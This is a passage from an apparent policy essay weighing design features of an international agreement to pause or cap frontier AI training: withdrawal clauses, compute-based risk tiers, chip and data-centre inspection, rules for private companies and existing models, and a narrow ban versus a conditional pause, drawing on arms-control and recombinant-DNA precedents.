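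The weak point in Finke's plan is that the agreement would lapse after five years, or seven at most, if the parties disagreed. New START also ended by expiring. States that cannot agree on when AI is safe may not agree on an extension either, and by then AI would probably be far more dangerous than when they signed. Finke suggests letting a subset of the parties decide, which would help. The Non-Proliferation Treaty went further, because a majority could extend it for everyone and the conference had no power to end it. An AI agreement could likewise keep its cap until the parties accept the ending conditions, and states that wanted to leave sooner could use the withdrawal clause. This default would be safer, but some states would refuse to sign on those terms.

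Five years is also an awkward length. Negotiators spent six years on the verification protocol for biological weapons and failed, so a new organisation might well need the whole term. But if g is 10, a fixed cap would be ten times as permissive after one year. Finke expects the parties to raise the cap over time, but they would have to keep lowering it to keep it equally strict.

An AI agreement therefore needs frequent reviews that can change the cap. NIH reviewed its recombinant DNA guidelines at least once a year and could revise them without asking Congress. The parties to the Biological Weapons Convention review it every few years, decide by consensus, and have rarely changed anything. Scher and colleagues would let a small executive council adjust their thresholds, which is closer to NIH's approach. The treaty could also schedule yearly cuts, so the cap would keep falling even if the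 council deadlocked.

Finke bases the four months' notice on how quickly a rival could build a data centre. A state outside the agreement could obtain enough chips for a training run at the cap and start building a data centre to house them. The fastest planned schedule for a gigawatt frontier data centre is 12 months, but the fastest any frontier facility has been built is about four months. With four months' notice, the leading parties could leave the agreement in time to stay ahead.

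A short notice period is a sensible way to protect a state that wants to leave, but it gives the others little time to respond. Britain, France and the United States took about 15 months after Japan gave notice in 1934 to sign a replacement naval treaty. A country leaving an AI agreement might not need to build anything, since it could switch data centres that run existing models to training as soon as the notice expired. The Soviet Union similarly prepared its 1961 nuclear tests during a moratorium. A short notice period would be safer if inspections continued until its last day and the agreement banned preparations.

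The phrase "extraordinary events" also needs a narrower definition. The United States used the same words to leave the missile defence treaty, and Russia could not challenge its reasons. An AI agreement could name the event Finke has in mind, which is a state outside the agreement coming close to training a system above the cap. It could also adopt the Paris Agreement's rule that no party may give notice of withdrawal in the first few years.

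Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outside state had a realistic chance of catching up, and cites the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty. That treaty is poor support for this, because any one of its five parties could end it for all of them. Withdrawal clauses carry over to AI mainly because the United States and China are unlikely to sign an agreement that lacks one.

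### Risk tiers

The scientists at Asilomar matched precautions to estimated risk, so most work could resume while the most dangerous experiments waited. The draft treaty similarly divides compute into banned, monitored and unrestricted levels. Tiers make a long halt easier to bear and let researchers collect the evidence needed to meet the condition for ending it. NIH could relax its rules with some confidence because scientists had kept working under them.

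Biologists could sort experiments into tiers by the organisms involved and use microbes too weak to survive outside the laboratory. AI developers have no equally dependable form of containment, and sorting models by compute puts some in the wrong tier. IT之家 reports that, according to McCandlish, a threshold of 10²⁶ operations left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, outside the rules. Tiers carry over to AI if regulators can move a model to a stricter tier after testing it.

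### Inspecting chips and data centres

Limits on frontier AI would be easier to verify than limits on biological weapons. A germ weapons laboratory can look like a vaccine plant, but a frontier training run needs a large building full of expensive chips and a lot of electricity, which makes it harder to hide, as battleships were in the 1920s.

Scher and colleagues would start by finding existing chips. Intelligence agencies and police would combine sales records, compulsory reports, electricity use, whistleblowers and surprise inspections. Governments would track new chips from the factory onwards, which is feasible because so few companies can make them. Inspectors would then have continuous access to the monitored data centres to check whether the chips were training new models or only running old ones. Later, tamper-resistant devices on the chips could do some of this checking in place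 of inspectors. Research leaves fewer physical traces, so the treaty would rely on interviews and whistleblowers to enforce its research restrictions.

Inspectors with that much access might learn military or commercial secrets, and Coe and Vaynman think this problem has made arms control so rare. The on-chip devices could limit what inspectors learn, as the American and Soviet factory sensor did, but governments would have to trust hardware that a rival might have tampered with.

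In *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, backslashN (2026) called Anthropic's disclosure about its training compute bad news for agreements that depend on monitoring compute, because dangerous systems may soon need so little compute that nobody will notice them. Another user replied that the disclosure covered most but not all of the year's Claude models, and that the largest had probably used more.

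The worry is premature. At the chip speed assumed earlier, a run of 10²⁶ operations would occupy about 29,000 H100s for 100 days, which would be hard to hide. A run of 10²⁴ operations would need only about 290 for the same period. Verification carries over better than most features, but it will work less well as algorithms improve, so governments that want to rely on it have a reason to start early.

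### Private companies

NIH's guidelines and the later pauses on pathogen research bound scientists who took government money. Rules tied to government funding would miss most frontier AI work. Voluntary restraint is more plausible than it was in 2023. As in 1974, only a few groups can do the riskiest work, and Amodei reports that Anthropic has begun working with evaluators inside the company. But each AI company loses customers if it slows down alone, whereas the biologists of 1974 mostly depended on a common funder.

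The American block on edited babies is a better model because it applies to anyone who needs the drug regulator's permission, whoever pays for the work. An AI law could similarly require a permit before anyone starts a large training run. Governments that track chips could also cut off the supply to a company that ignored the law. However, an AI regulator would have to start from nothing, without the experienced staff and century of legal authority that the drug regulator already had.

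### Systems already in use

The Biological Weapons Convention gave its parties nine months to destroy their stocks, and the naval powers scrapped ships. Destroying what already exists doesn't suit AI models that people use every day, and nobody can recall a model that its developer has released for free download. The halt to nuclear testing is a better precedent, because it let the weapons laboratories keep their existing bombs and budgets. The draft treaty would likewise let people keep using existing AI, so companies would still have something to sell.

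Leaving existing systems in use carries over to frontier AI, but regulators would have to keep testing those systems and restrict their use in training new ones. Unlike a stored bomb, an existing model can become more capable. *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers can improve a trained model by changing how it uses compute when answering. Existing models can also help train new ones. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of a larger model's capabilities but took about 3% of the compute to train. A compute cap that counted only the new training run would miss the larger model's contribution.

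### A narrow permanent ban or a wide conditional pause

These features could go into either of two broad designs. One is a narrow permanent ban on only the most dangerous systems or practices. Kaplan argues that developers must avoid "recursive self-improvement without human oversight", and a law could ban that permanently. The ban would not need an ending condition because the same work would be legal with proper oversight, much as the Biological Weapons Convention permits work on germs for peaceful purposes. Companies would also lose few of their current products, and states have most easily kept bans that required them to give up little, such as the ban on blinding lasers.

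The most serious objection to a narrow ban is that it might fail even if everyone tried to obey it. Companies could legally develop systems just short of the banned level of capability, and because they cannot reliably predict what a new system will be able to do, one of them might exceed that level without knowing. By contrast, the diplomats who banned blinding lasers could look at prototypes and know exactly what they were prohibiting.

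A wide conditional pause would stop development well before the line, which leaves room for error. The best precedent is the moratorium on recombinant DNA, but scientists resumed that work after seven months even though they had learned little about the hazards and hardly anyone was losing money. AI companies would lose billions, and the research needed to make superintelligence safe could take decades. The main weakness of a conditional pause is that people under that much pressure are likely to declare the condition met too early or abandon the pause.

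A narrow ban is easier to agree on and more likely to hold. But if dangerous abilities can appear without warning, a wide pause protects better for as long as governments can sustain it. Together, these points favour pausing only the largest training runs, using a size limit that falls each year, while smaller projects and existing products continue.
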